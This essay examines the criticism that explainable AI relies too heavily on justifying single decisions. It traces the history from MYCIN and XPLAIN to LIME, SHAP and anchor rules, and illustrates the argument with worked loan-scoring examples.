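# Over-reliance on justifying single decisions in explainable AI

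## The criticism and the terms it uses

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research and a set of tools for helping people understand AI systems and their outputs. Much of its work consists of giving reasons for single outputs, such as which patch of an X-ray led to a diagnosis or which words sent an email to the spam folder. Some researchers, many of them psychologists or veterans of earlier attempts to build explainable programs, think the field relies too heavily on such reasons. They argue that a reason for one output can persuade people while teaching them very little about the system.

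Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a computer model gave the applicant a low score. When she asks why, the bank says that her debts are high for her income and her credit history is only two years long. That answer is useful to her, since she can pay off some debt and apply again. But the loan officer may want to know how the system decides and when it fails. A decent answer would explain that the model estimates the chance of default from forty facts about each applicant, that debt counts heavily against tenants and much less against homeowners, and that scores are unreliable for self-employed people because the bank has lent to few of them. Nobody could work this out from the reasons for the refusal, so an officer who has heard only those reasons would not know to distrust the score of the next applicant, a self-employed carpenter.

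Describing a whole system in this way is hard because nobody wrote its rules down. A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training runs examples with known outcomes (past loans, repaid or not) through the function and adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the outcomes well, but it doesn't produce a list of reasons. Older AI programs mostly reasoned by logical steps, and a trace of those steps could serve as the start of an explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019) point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that newer learning techniques construct their own internal representations, which perform well but are opaque. Mathematically simple models can be hard to read too. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long literature review, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) give the example of a linear model, which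 multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A linear model with hundreds of weights explains almost nothing to a human reader.

### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did much to advance the field through its XAI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. The teams had three broad strategies. They could alter neural networks to learn more explainable features, use learning techniques that produce more readable models from the start, or treat a finished model as a black box and infer an approximate, readable model from its inputs and outputs.

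Gunning and Aha describe the intended users as people who depend on a system's output and have to decide what to do with it. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data system that produces many false alarms. Another is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to know when to use it again.

The programme's aims went well beyond explaining single decisions. DARPA's industry-day slides list an explanation of individual decisions alongside an understanding of the system's overall strengths and weaknesses, and the user's questions on the slides range from "Why did you do that?" to "When do you fail?" The methods look narrower. In the concept drawing that Gunning and Aha reproduce, a system labels a picture as a cat and gives fur, whiskers and claws as its reasons. A user beside it now thinks, among other things, "I know when you'll fail,"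 though those reasons don't show when the system will fail. The evaluation plan has the same gap. The system supplies an explanation that "justifies its recommendation, decision, or action", and researchers then measure, among other things, whether the user understands the overall model and can predict what it will do. Measuring overall understanding was sensible, but the plan relied on explanations of single decisions to produce it.

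The programme's user studies eventually included about 12,700 participants. Turek, by then the programme's manager, listed the main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide presentation. One was that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. A critic can discount this, since users can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. This is harder to dismiss, because if reasons for single outputs help people catch errors, they achieve some of what the critics want.

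The critics came largely from inside the programme. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, William Clancey names the members of the programme's psychology subgroup as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. Clancey had worked on explanation in expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s. He and Hoffman also wrote *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compares XAI with intelligent tutoring systems, programs that teach students a subject. They say that research on tutoring had already taught people a good deal about explanation and revealed many of its difficulties. The comparison suggests that the group thinks an explanation should teach the user something.

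### Local, global and other terms

A *local explanation* gives the reason a system produced one particular output, such as "Your debts are too high for your income." A *global explanation* describes how the system works or behaves across the range of its inputs. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) gives decision rules and readable approximations of a complex model as examples of global explanation, and notes a common view that local explanations are less overwhelming for novices.

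The distinction between global and local explanations is less clear in practice. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports on a large collection of cases in which people received explanations of complex systems. Global explanations often used single instances to illustrate a rule, and local explanations often contained a generalisation about a class of cases. For example, a bank clerk might tell an applicant that the model marks down anyone with less than three years of credit history. This gives a reason for one refusal and also describes a small part of how the system behaves in general.

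Some writers use *justification* as another name for local explanation, as Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) note in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. In the slightly narrower sense that matters most for the criticism, a justification is a local explanation that someone offers as a reason to accept an output. A developer who looks up why one case got a strange score is using a local explanation to find a bug, but not to justify the score.

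A *mental model* is a person's set of beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. According to Mueller and colleagues (2019), a good mental model also covers the system's *boundary conditions*, the limits beyond which it stops performing well. A loan officer can have a good mental model without knowing any of the numbers inside the software, as long as they know roughly what raises and lowers a score and that the scores for carpenters need checking.

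*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. By this standard, more trust is not always better. In the 2021 paper, Mueller and colleagues count justified mistrust as a good result of an explanation, because the user then knows which functions not to give the machine.

The word "over-reliance" can refer to two different problems here. A loan officer who accepts every score, including the wrong ones, relies too much on the system. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long called such unquestioning reliance complacency. When critics of XAI complain of over-reliance on justification, they mean that researchers and designers produce reasons for single outputs where something else would serve people better. That criticism could be true even if every loan officer ignored the machine. Blaming the researchers'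 habit for the officer's complacency requires the further claim that persuasive reasons lead people to accept outputs they ought to question.

### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the criticism runs as follows.

1. A justification of one output does not convey how the system works.
2. A justification can raise acceptance of a system without raising understanding of it.
3. Global explanations do more for understanding.
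4. The XAI field leans on justifications more than people's needs warrant.

**Therefore:** designers should make explanations that convey the system's overall operation.

This form of the criticism is a reconstruction from several of the group's publications. Mueller and colleagues come close to its core in one sentence of their 2019 review, where they write that over-reliance on justification "may also be problematic" because it focuses on local actions to the neglect of global operations and can aim at persuasion in place of "knowledge-level explanation". (The knowledge level is the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for describing a system by its goals and knowledge, apart from how these are implemented.) The sentence is cautiously worded, and it does not claim that global explanations work better or recommend anything to designers. Those parts of the criticism come from the group's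 other writing, and the support for them is uneven.

The least controversial claim is probably that a single justification does not explain how the system works. Most of the studies in the 2019 review gave participants local justifications. Mueller and colleagues note that these give the rationale for each decision, such as the most heavily weighted features, without directly explaining how the system works. They add that a user presumably forms a clearer mental model after seeing enough of them. The claim is therefore fairly safe for one justification but much less so for many. Outside the DARPA group, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues go further. In *Explaining Explaining*, they argue that systems built on machine learning cannot explain, because they are usually black boxes, and that the XAI movement gets around the problem by redefining "explanation".

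The group's 2019 review cites many studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept and rely on decision aids and recommender systems. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues added that explanations can persuade people even when they don't improve understanding. They connect this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's overconfidence in how well they understand complex systems, and warn that more explanatory material may simply make a system feel more trustworthy.

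Early in the 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues write that persuasion is among the goals of explanation, "but that comes only as a consequence of understanding" how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. This makes better sense as a norm, that an explanation should persuade people only through what it teaches them. It cannot be right as a description of how people behave, given what the group wrote two years later about persuasion without understanding.

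Replacing justifications with global explanations may not be enough to prevent unwarranted trust. The same review quotes a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that knowing why a decision aid might err increased people's trust in it and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why an aid errs is much closer to a global explanation than to a reason for one output.

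The claim that global explanations do more for understanding has the least support in these publications. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in 2021 that little research has compared the benefits of local and global explanations. They cite a 2020 master's thesis by their co-author Lamia Alam, which found that local justifications improved people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of understanding. This result is consistent with the claim, but it comes from a single thesis and is based on people's judgments of understanding rather than a test of it.

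According to the 2021 paper, recent research appears to focus on local justifications, although a well-known visualisation of a neural network's internal layers is an exception. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues similarly write in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the field has worked mainly on algorithms for explaining decisions and classifications and for judging whether a particular action is justified. Hoffman and colleagues also argue that interpretability tools, software that displays statistical analyses of a model, do more to justify a system's architecture to other computer scientists than to explain the system to anyone else.

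In *Beyond Algorithms*, a paper on healthcare, Mamun, Novak and Salwei make what sounds like the opposite complaint. They fault traditional XAI for concentrating on how the algorithm works, which may help developers but often does little for clinicians and patients. Mamun also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since feature weights displayed for one patient show something about the algorithm and also give a reason for one output. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat the field's bias as obvious.

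Judging whether something is "more than people's needs warrant" also takes some view of what people need, not just a count of explanation types. Needs differ from person to person. A local explanation may fully meet the needs of the refused applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, but it does not meet those of the officer who uses the scores all day.

The argument depends on what XAI is for. Hoffman and colleagues take its general objective to be a satisfying and useful understanding of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Mueller and colleagues hold that understanding leads to appropriate trust and reliance, which in turn improve performance. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want explanations of how the whole system works. Designers can accept it and still explain single decisions, and the group does not ask them to stop. In the 2021 paper they write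 that local and global explanations can reinforce one another, and that people often come to understand a complex system globally through a mixture of both. Their conclusion is about what a user should end up knowing, and a well-chosen set of single cases might be one way to provide that knowledge.

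## Justification, explanation and the knowledge level

Trouble with the word "justification" began among the builders of expert systems, about forty years before DARPA's programme. People had written the rules in these programs by hand, so the programs could show users in readable English which rules they had applied. The builders still came to think these answers lacked something, and they disagreed about how to supply it.

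### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians identify the organism behind an infection and choose a drug. Its medical knowledge was written as if-then rules. Under one rule, an organism that is round and gram-negative (a staining test result) is probably *Neisseria*, a conclusion given a strength of 0.8. The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions, often by looking up further rules or asking the physician.

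A physician using MYCIN could answer any of its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY prints the next rule in the chain, which uses the organism's category to work out its identity. The physician can also type HOW to ask how MYCIN established a fact. It cites another rule to explain how it established the point about oxygen, and prints "You said so" and the number of the question to explain how it established that the organism is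 gram-negative.

MYCIN produces these answers with a simple mechanism. During a session it stores a tree of its goals, with the rules it tried for each and whether they succeeded. It answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The rules all use the same 60 or so building blocks, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template, so the program can print any rule as a sentence. According to Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program treats WHY as a request to find the rule in which the current goal appears and the goal that rule serves. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN had no way to answer a "why" that meant anything else.

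Within those limits the answers were faithful, because MYCIN displayed the rules it was using. According to *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, a later workshop report, the two queries became the foundation of nearly all explanation facilities. Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that MYCIN's builders used the explanations every day to refine their models of disease. The builders could also ask each other why a rule was there, which a medical student with only the printout could not do.

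### The tetracycline rule

Clancey was once in the student's position. He joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule, in the version he published in 1983, forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he understood every word of the rule but had no idea why it was correct.

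The drug is prohibited because it settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the child's teeth. MYCIN could print the rule again, but it had no record of these steps between the drug and the prohibition.

The experts hadn't been careless, because those steps are the same for every child, so a program or a doctor can prescribe correctly without going through them. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or they came up with reasons so slowly that they clearly didn't think that way in practice.

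The reason behind a rule matters when a case is unusual. If an infection may kill a child, a doctor may have to accept the blackened teeth and prescribe tetracycline anyway. Clancey points out that you can break the rule deliberately if you know what it assumes. He also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis, a fungal infection, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Mueller and colleagues cite a MYCIN rule that links such infections to living in the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients hadn't been there. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. Somebody who understands why the Valley matters can make sense of these cases, but the rule doesn't state the reason.

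A replayed rule also omits the strategy that called it up. Clancey's main example here is a rule for bacterial meningitis, which says that if the patient is taking steroids, *E. coli* and two other organisms become suspects. He sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- *Support* is the medical reason for the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
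- *Structure* is how the subject hangs together. Steroids are one of several things that compromise a patient's defences, and the organisms in the rule are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
- *Strategy* is the plan for using the rest, such as looking for anything about the patient that should widen the list of suspects.

Support tells a student why the answer to the steroids question matters, and strategy tells her why the question comes up now.

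MYCIN had a strategy of sorts, implicit in the order of the conditions in its rules. For example, its rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17, so that the program doesn't ask the physician whether a young child drinks, but the check is written like any other medical condition in the rule. Elsewhere the order reflected no strategy. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. A physician who wondered why MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another might expect a medical reason, but often the only reason was the numbering.

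Clancey tried to put some of this back. He describes a program that took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated each as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also lowers the patient's defences. A larger project, NEOMYCIN, stored the strategy separately from the medical facts. Separating them took many hours with the rules' original authors, who had to help work out what their rules were for.

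Such reasons have no obvious stopping point. Anyone who keeps asking why in the tetracycline example soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey answers that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand, and few need to hear why black teeth are bad. This is plausible, but it makes satisfaction a poor sign that an explanation is true. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacteria because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, though Clancey says it still works as a memory aid.

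### How XPLAIN kept its reasons

William Swartout found the same gap in an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its useful one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

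*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the explanations printed by a program that advised on digitalis therapy. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate, but it was no use to someone who wondered what calcium has to do with digitalis. Other printouts listed bookkeeping that the computer needed but a doctor didn't, such as adding a condition to the "reasons of reduction".

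Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the baking powder is there, and a program can run well without containing its programmer's reasons for writing it that way. To keep those reasons, Swartout built XPLAIN, in which a second program, an automatic programmer, wrote the digitalis advisor and recorded how it did so.

The automatic programmer drew on a domain model, which held medical facts, including what causes what, and a set of domain principles, which were general methods. One principle was roughly that if something about the patient can cause a dangerous condition that the drug can also cause, the program should give less of the drug when it finds that factor. The automatic programmer searched the domain model for findings that fit this principle. High calcium and low potassium both fit, because each makes it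 more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat, and digitalis has the same effect. The automatic programmer wrote a piece of code for each finding and recorded the match that led to it.

When a user asked XPLAIN why it needed the potassium level, it explained that low potassium and digitalis have similar effects on the heart, so the advisor would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium. It could also print the underlying principle, followed by the findings the principle applied to.

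Swartout reserved the word "justification" for answers of this sort, which show why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". They deepen a user's understanding because one principle underlies many pieces of code, so a doctor who has grasped it can guess how the advisor will treat a finding she hasn't asked about. Swartout supports the claim of improvement by comparing the old and new printouts. The new ones are plainly better, but this comparison can't show how well doctors would then predict the advisor's behaviour.

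Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, blame poor explanations on developers' failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. The method requires that such reasoning exists, which is a problem for XAI because when training sets a model's weights, as at the bank, there is no designer's reasoning behind them to record.

### Recaps and reconstructions

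Swartout and his colleague Johanna Moore went on to criticize the practice of explaining a program by retelling what it did. According to Mueller and colleagues, in 1988 they called this the "recap as explanation myth". A recap can be true and still not make sense to users or tell them what they wanted to know. This mattered because physicians cared a great deal about explanation. Moore and Swartout noted a ranking of 15 abilities that a diagnostic program might have, in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

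The alternative that Moore and Swartout (1989) propose in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* treats explanation as a conversation. Their system records what each of its answers was meant to achieve and what it assumed about the user. If the user asks a follow-up question or misunderstands, the system can use that record to work out what went wrong and clarify, whereas MYCIN would have printed the same rule for every user.

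Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, separated explaining from reasoning altogether. They thought existing explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because the output was little more than a trace of the problem-solving steps. In their view, an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. Their system, REX, therefore used separate knowledge for explaining and for solving problems, and it built a story that led from the data to the conclusion.

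People also justify decisions with reasoning they didn't use to reach them. Clancey observed that physicians often reach a diagnosis without causal reasoning, then use a causal argument to check that everything fits. Few people would call this dishonest, and the patient probably learns more from the causal argument than from a list of the doctor's hunches.

Still, a reconstructed explanation can be wrong about how the program reasoned, whereas MYCIN's printout could hardly be wrong about which rule was in use. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied Wick and Thompson's approach to a program that plans how to machine parts on a lathe. Their tool works out *possible* lines of reasoning that may justify whatever the user has questioned, rather than relying on the trace. That may be enough for a machinist who wants to know whether the plan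 is sound. But it could easily mislead one who wants to know what the program will do with the next part, since the program may have reached its plan by different reasoning. XPLAIN ran less risk of this because its reasons came from the record of how the code was written, but this required building the whole advisor in a special way from the start.

### Four things that people call justification

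The word has picked up at least four meanings along the way, and arguments about XAI tend to slide between them.

- A *domain reason* makes a rule correct. Tetracycline blackens children's teeth, so don't give it to them. This is what Clancey called support and what Swartout called justification.
- A *design defence* tells other engineers why a system's architecture is a sound one. A team might show, for example, that its method of combining evidence is statistically optimal.
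- A *local reason* supports one output, like the bank's remark about the applicant's debts.
- A *vindication* shows that a decision was right by some legal, moral or professional standard.

Local reasons are easy to confuse with vindications. Suppose the bank's model marked an applicant down for living in a poor neighbourhood. The bank could accurately give her that reason without showing that the refusal was fair. Ethical arguments for justifying decisions to the people they affect are mostly about vindication. In 1983, Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but added that he meant making something clear more than showing it to be right or lawful.

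Mueller and colleagues are less careful in their 2019 review. They credit research on expert systems with distinguishing an explanation of how a system works that makes sense to users from a justification of its architecture or process that one AI researcher would present to another. They then call these "global explanation" and "local justification".

The label "local" doesn't fit an argument for an architecture. Such an argument is about the whole system and bears on every output, so if it has to be one or the other, it is global. The reason a bank gives an applicant for refusing a loan is local, but it doesn't mention the architecture. A developer could have an excellent defence of the design and no local reasons to offer, or the reverse. It is fair to criticise both kinds of justification for not aiming to teach users how the system behaves. To fix this, someone would have to rewrite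 the design defence for a new audience and extend the local reason to other cases.

The review also uses "justify" and "justification" in ways that don't fit its own equation. It criticizes early expert systems for being unable to justify their inferences, and offers the San Joaquin Valley rule as a clear example. There "justify" means giving the domain reason, and the lack of one is a defect. Elsewhere it warns that a justification can be deceptive, and gives the example of a developer who promotes a system by saying that the country's best physicians contributed to it, which is also a claim about the whole system.

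So the premise that a justification doesn't convey how a system works is about local reasons, and would be false, or at least much too strong, as a claim about domain reasons. According to Clancey, most of MYCIN's rules against giving a drug are based on some undesirable change in the body, so a student who understands the tetracycline rule will find the others easier to understand. However, a domain reason is primarily a fact about medicine, and it describes the program only to the extent that the program's behaviour follows it.

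### Newell's knowledge level

Mueller and colleagues contrast persuasion with "knowledge-level explanation" but don't define the second term. Newell had given it a fairly exact meaning in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Engineers can describe the same computer as a set of voltages, as logic circuits, or as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell added a level above the program, the knowledge level, at which one describes a system as an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. To predict what the agent will do, one applies what he called the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The description leaves out how the program stores or searches its knowledge.

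A navigation app's goal is to get the driver to her destination as quickly as possible, and its knowledge consists of a road map, typical speeds and current traffic reports. From this she can predict, without knowing the algorithm, that the app will route her off the motorway if there are reports of a jam ahead, and that it will send her into a jam that nobody has reported yet.

A knowledge-level account can be global without describing any mechanism. The bank could tell its loan officer that the model's goal is to estimate the chance of default, and that its only knowledge of an applicant is the forty facts in the applicant's file. This covers every applicant without mentioning the model's weights. The officer can then see that a woman who lost her job this morning will get the same score as yesterday unless someone updates her file. Knowledge-level accounts can also be local ("it left the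 motorway because it had a report of an accident"), so the distinction between knowledge and mechanism is independent of the one between global and local.

A knowledge-level explanation can also be read more loosely as one that gives the user some knowledge. This differs from the technical reading, because a physician who reads one of MYCIN's rules gains knowledge from a description of the program. A patient told that a system "chooses the best treatment given what it knows" learns almost nothing, even though that is a knowledge-level description. It is unclear which reading the review intends, but Clancey, who co-wrote it, at least knew the technical one, since he was preparing a paper called "The knowledge level reconsidered" in 1993. On the technical reading, knowledge-level explanation and persuasion can overlap, because "it contains what the best physicians know" is both a claim about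 a system's knowledge and a sales pitch.

The more serious problem is that the goals in a knowledge-level account may not be ones the system acts on. An observer who notices that MYCIN never gives tetracycline to young children might say that it aims to protect their teeth. That account predicts its behaviour well in ordinary cases. But it also implies that MYCIN would prescribe the drug if a child's life depended on it, which is false because the program has only a rule about age. The aim of protecting teeth belonged to the physicians behind the rule. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

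XPLAIN was only partly better off. Goals such as anticipating toxicity shaped the advisor's code while the automatic programmer was writing it, but the finished advisor was fixed. If a danger missing from the domain model had arisen, the advisor would have carried on as written.

The mistake is easier to make with trained models, because people tend to describe a model by the purpose they built it for. Suppose the bank had no good records of who repaid, so it trained its model on which past applicants its officers had approved. The bank still tells its staff that the model's goal is to avoid defaults. If the old officers were too generous to restaurant owners, the model will score them too high as well, and a loan officer who believes the bank will take those scores as evidence that restaurant owners are likely to repay. She would do better to check how often restaurant owners with high scores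 had repaid their loans.

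## What an explanation of one decision leaves out

A trained model has no reasons written by a designer that it could display, so developers usually explain it by probing it from outside. They change the input, observe how the output changes, and report which parts of the input made the difference. The critics' first premise is that this kind of explanation does not convey how the system works. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the explanation tools compute.

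### LIME and the neighbourhood of one input

A complicated model may behave quite simply close to any one input. LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on this. One of their examples is a classifier that reads newsgroup posts and decides whether each is about Christianity or atheism. To explain the label on one post, LIME goes through four steps:

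1. It makes thousands of variants of the post by deleting words at random.
2. It runs each variant through the classifier and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original post.
4. It fits a linear model to the results, using only a handful of words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

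L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original classifier and x is the post. The simpler model g comes from a set of readable models, here linear ones. The proximity measure πₓ gives each variant a weight that falls with distance from x at a rate the developer chooses. The error L is the weighted sum, over all variants, of the squared difference between the outputs of f and g. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, so LIME finds roughly the best imitation of f near x that K words allow.

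Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation that fits the model well near an input x may not fit it elsewhere, because features that matter locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. The fit can also be poor close to x if the model's behaviour changes sharply there. A list of image patches also cannot explain some kinds of behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro".

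Still, the newsgroup example complicates the critics' case, because an explanation of one output exposed a fault in the whole classifier. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts that Ribeiro and colleagues held back for testing, but LIME's explanation of its output for one post picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation alone could not show that the fault was general. That took the counts from the training data, which a developer could check but an ordinary user probably could not.

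### Shapley values

SHAP, another standard method, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which treats an input's features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP starts from the model's average output, the natural guess about an applicant you know nothing about. It then reveals her features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The order can affect the credit, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

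The formula for the credit φᵢ that goes to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and M is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the expected output for someone who has the applicant's values for the features in S and any values for the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in expected output when i is added to S.

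Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of sharing out credit that meets three conditions:

- The credits and the average output add up exactly to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its credit doesn't fall.

LIME with its usual settings can violate local accuracy or consistency, both of which Shapley values guarantee. But to calculate exact Shapley values, a bank with forty facts about each applicant would have to consider about a trillion sets of features. Software therefore often treats the features as independent, which means averaging over unrealistic applicants, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

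LIME and SHAP are both *feature attribution* methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Similarly, saliency maps colour the regions of an image that most affected the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would have altered the decision, such as an extra 5,000 in income. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that counterfactuals may be useful only to people who already have a mental model of the system's typical behaviour.

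### A loan score with two rules

Suppose a bank's model looks at just two things, income (in thousands) and type of job:

- For salaried applicants, the score is 0.5 + 0.01 × (income − 50).
- For self-employed applicants, the score is 0.5 − 0.01 × (income − 50).

A real model could learn a reversal like this by accident if the bank had lent to only a few self-employed people. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 80, that half are salaried and half self-employed, and that income and job type are independent.

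A salaried applicant who earns 80 scores 0.8, and the average score is 0.5, so there is 0.3 to share out. If SHAP reveals her income first, the expected score stays at 0.5, because people who earn 80 score 0.8 if salaried and 0.2 if self-employed. Revealing her job then lifts it to 0.8, and job type gets the whole 0.3. In the other order, income gets the whole 0.3. The average over the two orders is 0.15 for each feature. The same calculation for the other applicants gives this table:

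| Applicant | Score | Credit to income | Credit to job type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, earns 80 | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Salaried, earns 20 | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Self-employed, earns 80 | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Self-employed, earns 20 | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

A loan officer who sees only salaried applicants will learn that a higher income raises the score, even though it lowers the score for everyone else. A careful officer might notice that being salaried counts for one applicant and against another, and suspect that the two features interact, but she still couldn't tell what happens to the self-employed. LIME would do no better if its neighbourhood contained only salaried people with similar incomes. It would perfectly fit a line that rises by 0.01 for every extra thousand of income.

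Shapley values can mislead the applicant too. A self-employed woman who earns 80 scores 0.2 and learns that her income and her job each lowered her score by 0.15. Changing either one would raise her score to 0.8, but changing both would leave it at 0.2, the score of a salaried applicant who earns 20. She might still conclude that she should change both. The Shapley values correctly divide the credit for her score, but people easily mistake them for a forecast of how it would change.

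So far this supports the critics, but crude global summaries of the same model fail too. One common summary averages the size of each feature's Shapley values, ignoring their signs. Here that gives 0.15 for both income and job type, which hides the reversal. Another is the average effect of income across all applicants, which is zero because the two groups cancel out. Anyone who relied on it would think the bank ignores income.

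Two short rules describe the loan model properly. Among salaried applicants, a higher income raises the score, and among the self-employed, it lowers the score by the same amount. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds rules like these automatically. In one example, which has the same structure as the loan model, a feature's effect is +3 per unit in one half of the data, −3 in the other, and zero on average. The method searches for ways to split the data so that the average effect in each part is close to the effect in the individual cases.

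Herbinger and colleagues tested their grouping method on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. One useful split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. A single split left 30% of the original gap between the average and the individual effects. Using up to eight groups left only 4%, and the results for two other types of model were similar. The method works best when effects change abruptly. They acknowledge that smoothly changing effects may need many groups, and a user would struggle to read fifty rules.

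*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) describes the same trade-off in terms of memory. In one of its examples, an extra bathroom adds $17,000 to the predicted price of most houses and another $51,000 in large ones. If each rule contains n numbers, a reader has to remember only n numbers to use a single rule for all houses, but that rule fits badly. With a rule for each of k groups, the reader has to remember at most k times n numbers. Local explanations fit best, but to cover the whole model a reader would have to remember a separate set of numbers for every case. Bo and colleagues think people may still use local explanations to form a general understanding, because these are often the only ones available.

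### How far a reason reaches

In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin criticised LIME, which they had recently invented, because a linear explanation may be accurate around one case without showing which other cases it covers. They proposed if-then rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions that nearly always fixes the output, whatever the rest of the input is. In one example, a model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000, and the anchor is that she has no education beyond high school.

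Suppose the bank in the loan model approves anyone who scores above 0.5. The salaried applicant's income of 80 could not be an anchor by itself, because only half of the people who earn 80 are approved. The anchor would also have to include that she is salaried, and an officer who read it would see that it didn't apply to the self-employed.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME's linear explanations in simulations on salary and hospital readmission data. To do so, they had to decide for themselves how far from the original case each linear explanation applied. Anchors were more accurate at every level of coverage. Just two anchors accounted for the model's behaviour on 65% of the input space in the salary data and 81% in the hospital data. The researchers note that both models behaved simply over much of their range, which favours anchors.

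Rules tend to get longer as their scope widens. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports a test of this on heart-disease data.

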